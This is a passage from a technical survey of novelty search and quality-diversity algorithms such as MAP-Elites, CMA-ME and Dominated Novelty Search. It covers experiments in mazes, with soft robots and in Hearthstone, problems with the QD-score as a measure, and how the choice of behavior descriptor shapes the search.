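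**Doing without an archive.** The archive records where the search has been. Without it, a population could leave a region and later score highly for returning. Salehi et al. (2021) study this kind of cycling and interpret earlier comparisons as showing that novelty estimates are more reliable with an archive than with the population alone. Gomes and colleagues found that, with k = 5 and no archive, the success rate was not significantly lower than the best rate with either kind of archive. Mazes are small, though, and losing the record of past behaviors may do more harm in a larger behavior space. There is little reason to omit an archive when using one is practical. Candidates should also be compared with the current population, since Mouret found that using both worked better than using the archive alone.

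**Mixing novelty with fitness.** When much of the behavior space is useless, a designer can bring the objective back as part of the score. The simplest way is a weighted sum,

score = w × novelty + (1 − w) × fitness

with both parts scaled to the same range. *Novelty Search with Cross-Task Collaborative Discovery* (2026) treats this as a separate kind of problem, which it calls "novelty-augmented optimization", and reserves the term "pure novelty search" for collecting new solutions with no objective in the score. The distinction is useful, because a success with the weighted sum is not evidence that the objective was unnecessary.

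A second way is to treat novelty and fitness as separate goals. One candidate beats another if it is at least as good on both and better on at least one, so a candidate can survive by being very novel or very fit, even if it does poorly on the other goal. Gomes and colleagues used NSGA-II, a standard algorithm for such problems.

NSGA-II and the weighted sum with equal weights solved the mazes more often than any other method tested, including novelty alone. NSGA-II also covered the mazes more evenly than the weighted sum did, and only slightly less evenly than pure novelty search. However, using NSGA-II required switching off NEAT's protection of genetic variety, so the methods were not compared under quite the same conditions. Raising the weight of novelty to 75% removed most of the benefit, although earlier studies had found good results with weights from 50% to 80%. The best weight probably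 depends on the task.

These results qualify the case for abandoning the objective. In most of these mazes, the distance to the goal was misleading in places but still useful, and a search that used both distance and novelty did better than one that used novelty alone. Both mixtures compare fitness across the whole population, unlike quality-diversity methods.

Gomes and colleagues found that novelty search worked best with lower mutation rates than fitness-based search. With NEAT, the best rates were 0.1 to 0.6 for novelty search and 0.25 to 0.8 for fitness-based search, and higher rates made novelty search cover the mazes less evenly. They suggest that a fitness-based search needs mutation to keep its population diverse, whereas the changing novelty score already does this, so smaller mutations can refine the behaviors in the population. They also ran novelty search with a plain genetic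 algorithm that adjusts the weights of a fixed network. At its best mutation rate, this algorithm did as well as NEAT, provided the network had a suitable structure.

### Why it is not random search

Novelty search and random search both work without a goal, but random search spreads out over genotypes and novelty search over behaviors. Trying random weights for a robot's neural network samples genotypes evenly but behaviors very unevenly, because many different networks drive the robot into the nearest wall and few steer it through a winding corridor. In *Novelty search*, a theoretical paper from 2019, Doncieux, Laflaquière and Coninx propose that novelty search in the long run behaves like uniform random search in behavior space, so every region the robot can reach would have the same chance of receiving the next candidate.

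Candidates that land in a region with few stored points are far from their neighbors, so they score well and produce offspring. As the region fills up, scores there drop and candidates from other regions are more likely to be selected. Novelty search would therefore plausibly end up sampling behavior space evenly, which no program can do directly.

If the model is right, novelty search treats all regions alike and so divides its evaluations among them in proportion to their size. In the open maze of Gomes and colleagues, where 99.5% of the reachable space is irrelevant, only one candidate in 200 would land in the relevant part. The relevant share is much larger in a closed maze. The number of regions also grows quickly with the length of the descriptor, although Lehman and Stanley found that the hard maze remained solvable with a much longer descriptor.

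The model describes the long run and does not predict how soon a search will reach a particular place. Doncieux, Laflaquière and Coninx checked it against one classical experiment. *Quality-Diversity Algorithms Can Provably Be Helpful for Optimization* (2024) calls the model a hypothesis and the theory of novelty search preliminary. It also cites a 2023 result by Wiegand, who used the mathematics of nearest neighbors to show that novelty search converges in the space of archives. Neither the model nor Wiegand's result gives a bound on the number of evaluations that novelty search needs to reach a goal. The 2024 paper proves such bounds for MAP-Elites instead.

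### Evolvability

A search can cover behavior space only if its candidates have varied offspring. Researchers call the capacity to produce such offspring evolvability, although definitions differ. Doncieux and colleagues measured it by producing thousands of mutated offspring from each member of a population. They divided the behavior space into cells and calculated what share of the cells the offspring reached and how evenly the offspring were spread across them. They used these extra offspring only for the measurement, not in the search.

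They tested novelty search on a simple mathematical function, the hard maze and a simulated robot arm that pushes a ball. For comparison, they ran the same algorithm with random selection, with a fitness function and with a reward for moving beyond the area already explored. In all three tasks, individual candidates were more evolvable under novelty search than under any of the alternatives, and they stayed more evolvable long after the population had reached the limits of the space. It made little difference whether the archive stored random offspring or the most novel ones. Gomes and colleagues found an advantage for random archives, but the results don't conflict, because Gomes and colleagues measured which parts of the space a search had already covered, not which parts its current candidates could reach next.

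The reward for moving beyond the explored area sometimes increased evolvability at first, but it failed once candidates reached the edges of the space, because selection then favored those whose offspring stayed there. Under novelty search, no area stays the best permanently. Scores fall where the population gathers and rise again in areas it left earlier. Each time this happens, candidates whose offspring can travel far in a single mutation have an advantage. Consistent with this explanation, Doncieux and colleagues found that candidates under novelty search were younger and ended farther from their parents than under the other methods.

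To test this explanation, they ran novelty search for a while, saved the reference set, and replaced the population with random candidates. In one group of runs, the reference set continued to change, and evolvability soon recovered. In the other group, they froze the reference set, so that a given behavior always received the same score, and evolvability stayed low. A frozen novelty score is a fixed objective with a complicated shape, so the benefit seems to come from the score's continued change.

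Evolvability is not inevitable under novelty search, despite the paper's title. Two earlier studies, one with a two-legged robot and one in mazes with narrow corridors, found lower evolvability under novelty search than under a fitness function. Doncieux and colleagues accept these findings and argue that if nearly every mutation makes a robot fall or hit a wall, few offspring can travel from one novel area to another, so mobile candidates lose their advantage. A small population makes this worse, and the maze study used only 25 candidates.

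Gašperov and Đurasević (2023), in *On Evolvability and Behavior Landscapes in Neuroevolutionary Divergent Search*, describe another way in which novelty search might go wrong. Imagine a candidate whose offspring all behave very differently from their parent but much like one another. The first few of these offspring would look novel and survive selection, yet the candidate offers only one new direction. Gašperov and Đurasević identify such candidates with the ratio

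r = average distance between two offspring / average distance between parent and offspring

and call those with a low ratio "dissimila". They suspect that these play the part in novelty search that local optima play in a search by fitness. If so, Lehman and Stanley's claim that novelty search is immune to deception holds only for deception by the objective.

Fragile solutions are another problem, because novelty search does not keep candidates just because they succeed. A robot that has just learned to balance drops out of the population when its behavior is no longer new, perhaps before any of its offspring have improved on it. With a fitness function, a good walker stays until a better one appears, and it can produce offspring in the meantime. Doncieux and colleagues note that MAP-Elites may also avoid this problem because it stores the best candidate of each kind.

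## Keeping the best candidate of each kind

Novelty search does not reward doing something well. This did little harm in the closed mazes, where the descriptor was the end position. Reaching a new end position took some skill, so rewarding novelty also favored greater skill.

Lehman and Stanley lost this advantage when they tried to evolve virtual creatures with varied bodies. They described each creature by its height, mass and number of active joints, none of which depends on whether the creature can move. A typical run of novelty search with this descriptor collected many different bodies, but none that worked.

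Adding distance traveled as a second goal for the whole population helps only partly, because some bodies suit travel better than others. If medium-sized creatures are the fastest, a tall, light one still scores poorly even when it moves as well as its body allows, so the search spends most of its trials on medium-sized bodies.

### Competition among neighbors

Novelty search with local competition counts how many of a candidate's nearest neighbors performed worse than it did, using the neighbors that the program already finds to compute novelty. With 15 neighbors, the count runs from 0 to 15. For example, a heavy creature that travels three meters and beats 12 of its neighbors gets a higher count than a light creature that travels 20 meters and beats only four.

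The program uses a variant of NSGA-II to treat novelty and the local count as separate goals. Lehman and Stanley added a third goal that rewards genotypes with an unusual number of body parts. A new part often disrupts a creature's movement at first, and this reward gives evolution time to make use of the part.

The experiment compared four versions of the search, with 15 runs each, 1,000 creatures per generation and 500 generations. The versions rewarded distance traveled alone, novelty alone, novelty and distance compared across the whole population, or novelty with local competition. Rewarding novelty and distance across the whole population produced the creatures that traveled farthest, while local competition did about as well as rewarding distance alone. Local competition and novelty alone covered the range of bodies best.

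Lehman and Stanley also measured how well each version used the different kinds of body. They divided the space of bodies into bins and compared the best creature in each bin with the best that any run had found there. The version with local competition scored highest, and a single run of it often kept worm-like, one-legged and four-legged creatures together. The two versions with a shared distance score usually settled on one body plan. However, the version with local competition also compared genotypes locally, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of comparing performance locally.

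### The MAP-Elites algorithm

Mouret and Clune admired this method but considered it too complicated. It maintains both a population and an archive, and it still compares local scores across the whole population. The search can also cycle between regions, so it is hard to predict where the effort will go. Their alternative, MAP-Elites (Multi-dimensional Archive of Phenotypic Elites), keeps only an archive.

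The designer first chooses a measure of quality and a few features, and divides each feature into ranges. Every combination of ranges is a cell. Ten ranges of height and ten of weight, for example, give 100 cells. The program then works as follows:

1. It creates an empty map with room for one candidate per cell.
2. It generates and tests a batch of random candidates and puts each one in the cell that matches its features. If several belong in the same cell, it keeps the best.
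3. It picks a filled cell at random and copies its elite, the best candidate found there so far.
4. It alters the copy by mutation, crossover or both.
5. It tests this child and records its quality and features.
6. It finds the child's cell. If the cell is empty, the child goes in. If not, the child replaces the elite only if it is better.
7. It returns to step 3 until the time or the budget for tests runs out.

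Suppose the elite for robots weighing five to six kilograms walks at 0.5 meters per second. Its child weighs 6.5 kilograms and walks at 0.3. An ordinary search would probably discard the child because it is slower than its parent. MAP-Elites compares the child with the elite in the next cell and replaces that elite if it walks at only 0.2. The parent keeps its own cell either way. Progress on lighter robots can therefore help the search find good heavier ones.

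In one experiment, Mouret and Clune traced where the elites came from. Most had parents in the same part of the map, though often not in an adjacent cell. But over many generations, the four lineages they followed crossed large parts of the map. This fits the idea that candidates of one kind serve as stepping stones to another.

A finished map may still have empty cells. Either no candidate can have those features, or the search failed to find one, and the map alone does not show which.

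### Three experiments from 2015

For an ordinary search, it is often enough to report the quality of the best candidate, but a collection needs other measures as well. One is coverage, the share of cells that a run fills. Since some cells may be impossible to fill, Mouret and Clune include in the total only those that at least one run of any method filled.

Reliability and precision both use the ratio of each elite's score to the score of the best candidate that any run found for its cell. Reliability is the average ratio over all cells that any run filled, counting zero for each cell that the run being measured left empty. Precision is the average over only the cells that this run filled. A search that finds three excellent candidates and nothing else has high precision and low reliability.

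The first experiment evolved neural networks that take eight pixels as input and detect whether certain patterns appear on both the left and the right side. Quality was the percentage of correct answers over all 256 possible inputs. The features were the network's total connection cost and its modularity, which is how far it divides into separate parts. According to the settings in the methods section, each run tested about 20 million networks on a map that ended with 512 × 512 cells.

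Over 20 runs per method, MAP-Elites beat an ordinary evolutionary algorithm, novelty search with local competition and random sampling on all four measures (p < 10⁻⁷). It even found better single networks than the evolutionary algorithm, which searched only for quality. Mouret and Clune attribute this to deception in the task. Random sampling came second in coverage, ahead of novelty search with local competition, a result they could not explain.

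The second experiment evolved soft robots in a simulator. Each robot occupied a 10 × 10 × 10 grid of cubes, each of which could be empty or contain a stiff material like bone, a soft tissue or one of two kinds of muscle. Quality was the distance covered in ten simulated seconds, and the features were the percentages of bone and of filled cubes. Earlier researchers had struggled to evolve robots that used much bone. With bone as a feature of the map, the search looked for the best robot at every level of bone.

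MAP-Elites had higher coverage and reliability than both an ordinary evolutionary algorithm and one that also rewarded diversity (p < 0.002). Its best robots were not significantly better than theirs, and its precision was lower (p < 0.01). Each run tested about 1.4 million robots across a map of 16,384 cells, an average of fewer than 90 per cell, whereas the other algorithms concentrated on a few cells. Mouret and Clune expect longer runs to close the gap in precision.

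The maps also showed a pattern that the best robot alone would not have shown. More bone generally made robots slower, but a narrow strip covering only about 7% of the space contained unusually fast ones. These were upright sheets one cube thick, which benefited from a quirk of the simulator.

The third experiment used a real robot arm with three motors joined by flexible tubes. The single feature was the horizontal position of the arm's tip, divided into 64 cells, and quality was the tip's height, so the map traced the upper limit of the arm's reach. Where many combinations of joint angles reached this limit, random sampling and a systematic grid of angles found it about as well as MAP-Elites. Where few did, MAP-Elites found higher points, and the systematic grid left much of the range nearly empty. The number of trials per MAP-Elites run is given as 640 in the main text but 420 in the methods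 section.

Mouret and Clune called the paper a preliminary draft and planned to repeat every experiment. The soft-robot comparison included only eight finished runs of MAP-Elites, seven of a second algorithm and five of a third. They also considered the arm data too preliminary for reliable statistics. The results are good evidence that MAP-Elites fills a map well, but weaker evidence that it finds better single solutions than an ordinary search.

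### Cells for long descriptors

Each added feature multiplies the number of cells in a grid. Five ranges for each of six features give 15,625 cells. With 24 features, even two ranges each give nearly 17 million. At 50 features, the table recording where each cell's contents are stored would need 4,096 terabytes of memory.

*Using Centroidal Voronoi Tessellations to Scale Up the Multi-dimensional Archive* (Vassiliades, Chatzilygeroudis and Mouret, 2016) describes a version of MAP-Elites in which the designer sets the number of cells directly. Before the search starts, the program scatters many random points over the behavior space and groups them into, say, 10,000 clusters. The center of each cluster becomes the center of a cell, and a candidate belongs to the cell with the nearest center. Such regions are called Voronoi cells. The rest of MAP-Elites stays the same.

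They tested the method on a simulated six-legged robot, using 20 runs per setting. Each figure is the median, over those 20 runs, of the best walker's speed.

| Features | Grid cells | Best speed with grid | Best speed with 10,000 Voronoi cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 15,625 | 0.47 m/s | 0.47 m/s |
| 12 | 531,441 | 0.21 m/s | 0.45 m/s |
| 24 | 16,777,216 | 0.16 m/s | 0.44 m/s |

The grids with 12 and 24 features fitted in the computer's memory but still produced slow robots. When there are millions of cells, most children land in an empty one and survive however badly they walk. The program then picks parents from an enormous collection of mostly poor candidates. With fewer cells, more candidates compete for each one. The number of cells still has to be chosen carefully, because the best speed also dropped when Vassiliades and colleagues used 100,000 Voronoi cells.

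The method still requires knowing the behavior space in advance. If the points on a robot's path through a maze were chosen independently, they would describe impossible jumps across the maze, and many cells would stay empty. Vassiliades and colleagues therefore generated only sequences of points that a robot could follow without exceeding its top speed. They recommend other methods when the limits of the space are unknown or most combinations of features are impossible.

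### Better ways to produce children

MAP-Elites usually alters an elite by adding random noise of a fixed size, without adjusting the noise based on which mutations worked. CMA-ES, a widely used optimizer for lists of numbers, adapts its search using earlier results. It draws a batch of candidates from a bell-shaped distribution around a center and ranks them. Then it shifts the center toward the best ones and stretches the distribution in the directions that led to them.

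In *Covariance Matrix Adaptation for the Rapid Illumination of Behavior Space* (2019), Fontaine, Nikolaidis and colleagues combined CMA-ES with MAP-Elites to make CMA-ME. Several CMA-ES searches run side by side and share one map. In the version they preferred, candidates that fill an empty cell rank first, in order of quality, followed by those that replace an elite, in order of how much they improve on it. If a search's whole batch leaves the map unchanged, that search restarts from a randomly chosen elite.

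They tested it on the digital card game Hearthstone, where a small neural network with 104 weights scored the state of the game. Quality was the average difference in health between the players at the end, and the features were the number of cards in hand and the length of the game. They ran each method five times, with 50,000 networks per run and a map of 100 × 100 cells. The QD-score in the last column is the sum of the elites' quality over all filled cells.

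| Method | Best win rate | Cells filled | QD-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES | 43.4% | 16.49% | 15,275 |
| MAP-Elites | 48.6% | 21.23% | 30,122 |
| CMA-ME | 64.1% | 28.87% | 63,396 |

CMA-ME did best on every measure. Fontaine and colleagues suggest that CMA-ES did worse because of deception, since aggressive play wins a few games early on while learning to control the board may be more useful later. In a separate test on a smooth mathematical function without this deception, CMA-ES found the best single solution. It covered far less of the map than CMA-ME, which is acceptable if the designer needs only one solution.

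Fontaine and Nikolaidis (2022), in *Covariance Matrix Adaptation MAP-Annealing*, list three weaknesses of CMA-ME: it abandons the objective too early in favor of exploration, it struggles where quality hardly changes, and it performs poorly on maps with few cells. Their successor algorithm, CMA-MAE, gives each cell a threshold that starts low and rises gradually as good candidates arrive. It ranks a candidate by how far its quality exceeds this threshold, rather than the quality of the cell's elite.

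A learning rate between 0 and 1 sets how fast the threshold rises. If the threshold is 0, the rate is 0.1 and a candidate of quality 50 arrives, the threshold rises to 5. A second candidate of quality 48 then counts as an improvement of 43, but it would count as no improvement under CMA-ME because the elite is better. The search therefore spends longer in a promising area before the rising threshold makes it move elsewhere. *Training Diverse High-Dimensional Controllers by Scaling Covariance Matrix Adaptation MAP-Annealing* (2022) explains that the method behaves like CMA-ES at a rate of 0, because the threshold never moves, and like CMA-ME at a rate of 1. The threshold can be lower than the quality of the best candidate found, so the program has to store the best candidates separately.

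Some problems allow more direct steps. If the program can calculate how a small change in each parameter would affect the quality and each feature, it can choose a direction instead of trying random ones. *Differentiable Quality Diversity* (2021) introduced two methods that do this. They produce a child by

child = parent + c₀ × (gradient of quality) + c₁ × (gradient of feature 1) + c₂ × (gradient of feature 2) + …

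A large positive c₀ mainly raises quality. A large positive c₁ mainly raises the first feature, and a large negative one mainly lowers it. The simpler method, OMG-MEGA, chooses these numbers at random and otherwise works like MAP-Elites. CMA-MEGA uses CMA-ES's approach to learn which combinations improve the map.

A robot simulator often provides no such gradients, so the program has to estimate them from extra trials. *Approximating Gradients for Differentiable Quality Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compared PGA-MAP-Elites, which improves elites using a neural network trained to predict reward, with versions of CMA-MEGA that estimate gradients. The version that came closest to PGA-MAP-Elites showed no significant difference from it in QD-score on any of the simulated robots. That version used about 5,000 gradients of the objective per run, against 5 million for PGA-MAP-Elites.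 It also spent a large part of its trials estimating the gradients of the features, so its total computation was not a thousand times smaller.

### Competition without cells

Better mutation does not help with cells that no candidate can reach. Bahlous-Boldi, Janmohamed and colleagues (2025), in *Dominated Novelty Search*, removed the cells altogether. Their method resembles novelty search, except that it measures a candidate's distance only from better candidates:

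score of i = (1/k) × Σ dist(i, j), summed over the k nearest candidates j that have higher quality than i

If fewer than k candidates are better, the program uses all of them. No candidate is better than the best one, so it gets an infinite score and always survives. After each round of reproduction, the program keeps a fixed number of the highest-scoring candidates.

For example, with k = 2, three candidates might lie on a line: A at position 1 with quality 9, B at position 2 with quality 8, and C at position 7 with quality 3. A scores infinity because no candidate is better. B scores 1, its distance from A, which is the only better candidate. C is 5 away from B and 6 away from A, so it scores the average, 5.5. If there is room for two, A and C survive. B is eliminated, even though it is much better than C, because it is similar to A and worse. A candidate can therefore survive by improving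 or by moving away from those that outperform it.

Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues ran each method ten times on simulated robots. Their method had significantly higher coverage and QD-scores than MAP-Elites for a two-legged walker and for a four-legged robot among obstacles (p < 0.001). In both tasks, some combinations of features are impossible, but the MAP-Elites grid still includes cells for them. For the four-legged robot on open ground, where an ordinary grid suits the space, the two methods did about equally well. Their method also beat MAP-Elites in a maze at every descriptor length tested (p < 0.05).

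The designer still has to choose the population size, the value of k and the scale of each feature. The values of k tried in one maze made no significant difference, but scaling affects every distance. If height is in centimeters and weight in kilograms, a small difference in height may count for more than a large difference in weight. There is no minimum quality, so in an open space a useless candidate may survive by being far from everything better.

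### What changes a QD-score

Pugh, Soros and colleagues introduced the QD-score when they compared descriptors in mazes. The score increases when a search fills a cell or improves an elite, so it combines coverage and quality in one number. Vassiliades and colleagues object that both coverage and the QD-score depend on how the designer divides the behavior space.

Suppose two runs search a space with six cells in a row. Run P fills the first five cells with elites that score 4, 4, 3, 3 and 2. Run Q fills only the first two, with elites that score 9 and 8. When the designer merges cells, only the better elite in each merged cell counts.

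| How the runs are scored | Run P | Run Q |
|---|---|---|
| Six separate cells | 4 + 4 + 3 + 3 + 2 = 16 | 9 + 8 = 17 |
| Neighboring cells merged in pairs | 4 + 3 + 2 = 9 | 9 |
| Only the first two cells merged | 4 + 3 + 3 + 2 = 12 | 9 |
| Six cells, with 1 added to every quality | 5 + 5 + 4 + 4 + 3 = 21 | 10 + 9 = 19 |

With the same candidates throughout, Q wins with the original cells, the runs tie when all neighboring cells are merged, and P wins when only the first two are merged. These results don't show which collection is more useful, because that depends on whether someone needs two excellent solutions or five mediocre ones.

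The last row changes the zero point of the scale. The QD-score works only if quality is never negative, because otherwise filling a cell with a poor candidate would lower the total. Measures that can be negative must first be shifted upward, and the larger the shift, the more it favors the run with more filled cells. In Hearthstone, the best network that MAP-Elites found had a quality of −0.969, so its QD-score of 30,122 must come from a shifted scale. CMA-ME's score was 2.1 times as high, but a larger shift would bring that ratio closer to 1.36, the ratio of the numbers of cells filled. Reports should therefore give coverage and best quality alongside any QD-score.

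Researchers can make the comparison depend less on one grid. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues placed the final candidates of every method on a separate grid with randomly chosen centers, so that MAP-Elites gained no advantage from being scored on the cells it had searched with. Repeating the comparison with different numbers of cells would also show whether the ranking of methods holds.

Vassiliades and colleagues instead tested whether the collections were useful. They evolved networks that controlled a robot in a maze with several routes to the goal, then tested the stored networks in 16 versions of the maze, each with only one route open. In every version, the typical collection included a network that brought the robot within 10 units of the goal, which is half the robot's width. But only 1% to 4% of the stored networks came within 20 units. This approach needs no grid to score the results,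 but the designer must decide which tests represent future needs.

Noise in the quality measurements raises the QD-score even when the candidates do not improve, because a program that replaces an elite whenever a child measures better will keep measurements that are too high by chance. Suppose every candidate in a cell has a true quality of 5, and each test adds or subtracts 1 with equal probability. After ten candidates, the stored quality is almost certainly 6. Six such cells would have a QD-score of 36, although the true total is 30. A new candidate with a true quality of 5.5 would then measure below the stored elite half the time. Noise in the features similarly raises coverage, because a candidate that lands in a rare cell by accident may stay there.

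Averaging several tests reduces the problem. In the Hearthstone experiment, each network played 200 games. For a network that wins half its games in the long run, the measured win rate would still typically be off by about 3.5 percentage points. That error alone is too small to explain the 15.5-point gap between CMA-ME and MAP-Elites. But repeated testing is slow, and each run of 50,000 networks took 12 hours on a cluster of 500 processors. A faster option is to retest only the finished collection and calculate the score from the new results. This corrects most of the inflation in the reported score, but it does not recover better candidates that lost to a lucky elite during the search.

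## Choosing the behavior descriptor, and how the goal comes back in

Novelty scores and maps of elites both depend on the behavior descriptor, which the designer usually chooses by hand to suit the domain. According to Lehman and Stanley, this choice "biases the search in a fundamentally different way" from a fitness function. Their maze descriptor reflected the task of reaching a place, although the program never used the goal's location. The more a designer must know about the goal to choose a descriptor that works, the stronger the case that the search still has an objective, hidden in the descriptor.

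### The same robots under five descriptors

In the worked example of the novelty score, robot X stopped at (2, 9) and robot Y at (9, 3). The stored points were (8, 3) and a cluster of four at (1, 1), (1, 2), (2, 1) and (2, 2). With three neighbors, X was more novel than Y.

If the descriptor keeps only the x coordinate, the stored points become 1, 1, 2, 2 and 8, X becomes 2 and Y becomes 9. X's three nearest neighbors are at distances of 0, 0 and 1, so its score falls to 0.33. Y's are at distances of 1, 7 and 7, so Y scores 5.00 and the ranking reverses.

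| Descriptor | Score of X | Score of Y | More novel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both coordinates | 7.36 | 5.12 | X |
| y coordinate only | 6.67 | 0.67 | X |
| x coordinate only | 0.33 | 5.00 | Y |
| Both coordinates, with x doubled | 7.43 | 10.06 | Y |
| Distance from a goal at (9, 4) | 0.47 | 4.44 | Y |

The robots, the stored points and the formula are the same in every row. The fourth row is equivalent to recording x in half-meters and y in meters. In the last row, X is 8.6 units from the goal and the four clustered points are 7.3 to 8.5 units from it, so X looks much like them, although it stopped in a different part of the maze.

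### Longer, coarser and goal-based descriptors

Lehman and Stanley tested how much the choice of descriptor matters on their hard maze. Novelty search using the end position as the descriptor had solved the maze in 39 of 40 runs, with about 35,000 evaluations each. They ran the search 40 times with each new descriptor.

The longest descriptor recorded the robot's position 200 times during a trial, which gave 400 numbers instead of two. The search still reached the goal without any significant loss of speed, even though such a large behavior space contains many detours that end in the same place. Lehman and Stanley suggest that NEAT helped, because it starts with small networks. Erratic paths generally need larger networks, so the search finds simpler and more regular paths first.

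They also made the descriptor less precise by laying a grid over the maze and describing each robot by the center of the square where it stopped. They tried 24 grids, ranging from 2 × 2 squares to one about as precise as the original coordinates. Only four of the 960 runs failed to solve the maze within 500,000 evaluations. The two coarsest grids slowed the search, which was slowest with the 4 × 4 grid, at an average of 117,107 evaluations. Even with only 16 possible descriptions, it did far better than a search that rewarded robots for stopping close to the goal.

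For the last variation, Lehman and Stanley used the fitness measure itself as the descriptor. A robot scored well if its distance from the goal was unusual, whether large or small. This solved the maze in 11 of 40 runs, compared with four for the ordinary fitness function. They report the difference as significant (p < 0.05), but they used a one-tailed test, and a two-tailed test on the same counts would not be significant at that level. The difference between these 11 successes and the 39 with end position as the descriptor is much clearer.

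Distance from the goal works poorly as a descriptor because it gives the same value to every robot on a circle around the goal, including robots on opposite sides of a wall. After one robot has reached a certain distance by driving into a dead end, a robot at the same distance on the open route gets a low novelty score. Lehman and Stanley conclude that merging behaviors does harm when it hides stepping stones, but they think it is probably better to merge behaviors that differ only in ways unrelated to the objective. To follow this advice, a designer has to know which differences are related to the objective.

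### Which candidates to treat as the same

Kistemaker and Whiteson (2011), in *Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search*, gave the idea of a stepping stone a more exact form. They consider what would happen to a genotype's descendants if mutation alone acted on them, without selection or crossover. After K generations, the probability of arriving at genotype y is

P_K(y) = Σ P_(K−1)(z) × (probability that mutating z produces y), summed over all genotypes z

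The calculation starts with the original genotype, which has probability 1 at K = 0. Adding up the probabilities of all genotypes with fitness f gives the probability that a descendant will have that fitness, which Kistemaker and Whiteson call the descendant fitness probability. Two genotypes have the same prospects if these probabilities match for every number of generations and every fitness value.

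Their illustration is a 4 × 4 grid in which each square represents a genotype. The best square is (3, 3), and fitness drops by one with each step away from it. A mutation either changes nothing or moves to an adjacent square, with all options equally likely. The corners (3, 0) and (0, 3) have the same prospects because they are mirror images. The square (1, 2) is three steps from the best square, as the corners are, so it has the same fitness. But if adjacent squares are those that share a side, two of its five options are improvements, compared with one of three for each corner. Genotypes with equal fitness can therefore have different prospects, which is the problem with using distance from the goal as a descriptor.

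A descriptor can treat any two genotypes as the same or as different, and either choice can be right or wrong:

| | Same prospects | Different prospects |
|---|---|---|
| Same descriptor value | The search avoids exploring both | The search may overlook the better one |
| Different descriptor values | The search wastes effort on both | The search can pursue each separately |

Kistemaker and Whiteson tested these effects on a 100 × 100 grid, using a simple genetic algorithm instead of NEAT. The search started at (0, 0) and had to reach (99, 99), and each mutation could move an individual up to three squares along each axis. They ran each setting 70 times, for at most two million evaluations per run.

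In one test, each genotype contained four points on the grid, but only the first had to reach the goal. Of the 70 runs, 29 failed when the descriptor included all four points, and 21 failed when it included three. With only the relevant point in the descriptor, runs took an average of 63,440 evaluations.

That descriptor still caused some redundant work, because squares that mirror each other across the diagonal from start to goal are equally promising. Kistemaker and Whiteson folded the grid along this diagonal, so that mirror-image squares such as (20, 70) and (70, 20) had the same descriptor value. The average number of evaluations fell to 27,427. They then folded the grid along the other diagonal instead. This makes the behavior space equally small, but it merges squares near the start with squares near the goal, including the start and the goal themselves. Only 6 of the 70 runs succeeded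 with this fold.

Merging neighboring squares into larger blocks never made the search faster, because novelty search already treats neighbors as similar and rarely explores both. Merging slowed the search when the blocks were large compared with the mutations. The slowdown rose sharply between block widths of 2 and 5 with mutations of up to three squares, and between 10 and 20 with mutations of up to 12. All candidates inside a block look the same, so the search wanders at random until a mutation leaves the block. This may also be why the coarsest grids slowed the search in Lehman and Stanley's maze.

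Real problems rarely contain exact mirror images, so Kistemaker and Whiteson added a wall to a smaller grid. Mirror-image squares then no longer had exactly the same prospects. Folding only the part of the grid where the prospects remained similar cut the search effort by more than half. Folding the rest as well seemed to increase the effort slightly, but the results varied too much to be sure.

Nobody can calculate these probabilities for a neural network that steers a robot. For mazes, Kistemaker and Whiteson assumed that robots with similar end positions have similar prospects. They compared two descriptors, the end position alone and a list of eight positions along the route. They expected the end position to do better only where the earlier positions were weakly correlated with it, because only then would the list separate many robots that the end position alone treats as the same.

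The hard and medium mazes matched this prediction. In the hard maze, the correlation was high and the descriptors did not differ significantly in performance. In the medium maze, the correlation was lower and search using the end position solved the task faster. Another reason the 400-number descriptor did no harm in the hard maze may be that successive positions depend on one another, so most of the extra numbers add little new information.

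A third maze, the star maze, contradicted the prediction. The correlation was only slightly higher than in the medium maze, but the search was much slower with the end position as the descriptor than with the eight positions. Robots often got stuck in the star maze's many narrow corridors, so very different networks ended up with nearly the same end position. Kistemaker and Whiteson suspect that the whole route, not just where it ends, affects how promising a network's offspring are. If so, the end position can be a poor descriptor even though the fitness function depends only on it.

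Given these results, Kistemaker and Whiteson find it ironic that novelty search is supposed to work independently of fitness but relies on prior knowledge "inherently connected" to it. They add that finding a good descriptor may be as hard as solving the original problem. Choosing one with confidence would require knowing the descendant fitness probabilities, and anyone who knew those would already know the fitness of every genotype.

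Their evidence for this conclusion is strongest on the artificial grid, where they could calculate the prospects exactly. The conclusion also concerns the best possible descriptor, which a designer does not always need to find. In the hard maze, many imperfect descriptors worked well enough.

### Descriptors that lead toward quality

Quality-diversity methods also reward quality, so they might depend less on a good descriptor. Pugh and colleagues began to test this in 2015 by studying how the match between descriptor and quality affects different algorithms. They call a descriptor aligned with quality if finding new behaviors also tends to lead to higher quality. Most published uses had relied on unaligned descriptors, such as the height and mass of the virtual creatures, because the variety people want often has little to do with performance.

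In *Quality Diversity*, the same team gives two signs of an aligned descriptor. Candidates with the same descriptor value should have similar quality, and the best possible quality should be similar for neighboring values. The end position in a maze shows both signs, because each position has exactly one distance from the goal and nearby positions have nearly the same distance.

These signs are useful but not sufficient. Distance from the goal passes both checks perfectly because it is the quality measure itself, yet searches using it solved the hard maze in only 11 of 40 runs. The checks compare how good candidates are now, without measuring how good their offspring might become.

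The team compared the end position with a descriptor based on heading. For the heading descriptor, they divided each trial into five equal parts and recorded whether the robot mostly faced north, east, south or west in each, which gives 4⁵ = 1,024 possible behaviors. A search can find all 1,024 without any robot reaching the goal.

The three mazes each have several routes to the goal. The small maze has a single trap around the start and allows plenty of time. The other two, called gauntlets, each have four routes, larger traps and a strict time limit, and each route is a chain of smaller mazes. Some routes are easier than others in the asymmetric gauntlet, while all four are about equally difficult in the symmetric gauntlet, which makes it the hardest of the three.

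The experiment compared 15 methods. One used fitness alone. Ten came from five algorithms, including novelty search, local competition and variants of MAP-Elites, each tested in one version that used headings and another that used end positions. The remaining four used both descriptors together. Each method had 20 runs per maze, for a total of 900 runs.

The team measured how far the robots got along the routes to the goal and how good a collection each method built. It always scored the collections by QD-score over the 1,024 heading patterns, even when headings had not guided the search. It measured quality by the length of the drivable path to the goal, although the searches could use only the straight-line distance, which can be misleading.

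| Maze | Reaching the goal | QD-score over headings |
|---|---|---|
| Small | Every method succeeded in every run | Headings generally did better than end positions; using both was among the best |
| Asymmetric gauntlet | End positions beat fitness; headings did worse than fitness | Headings and end positions did about equally well; one method using both was best |
| Symmetric gauntlet | End positions beat fitness; headings did worse than fitness | End positions did better than headings; using both tied with the best end-position method |

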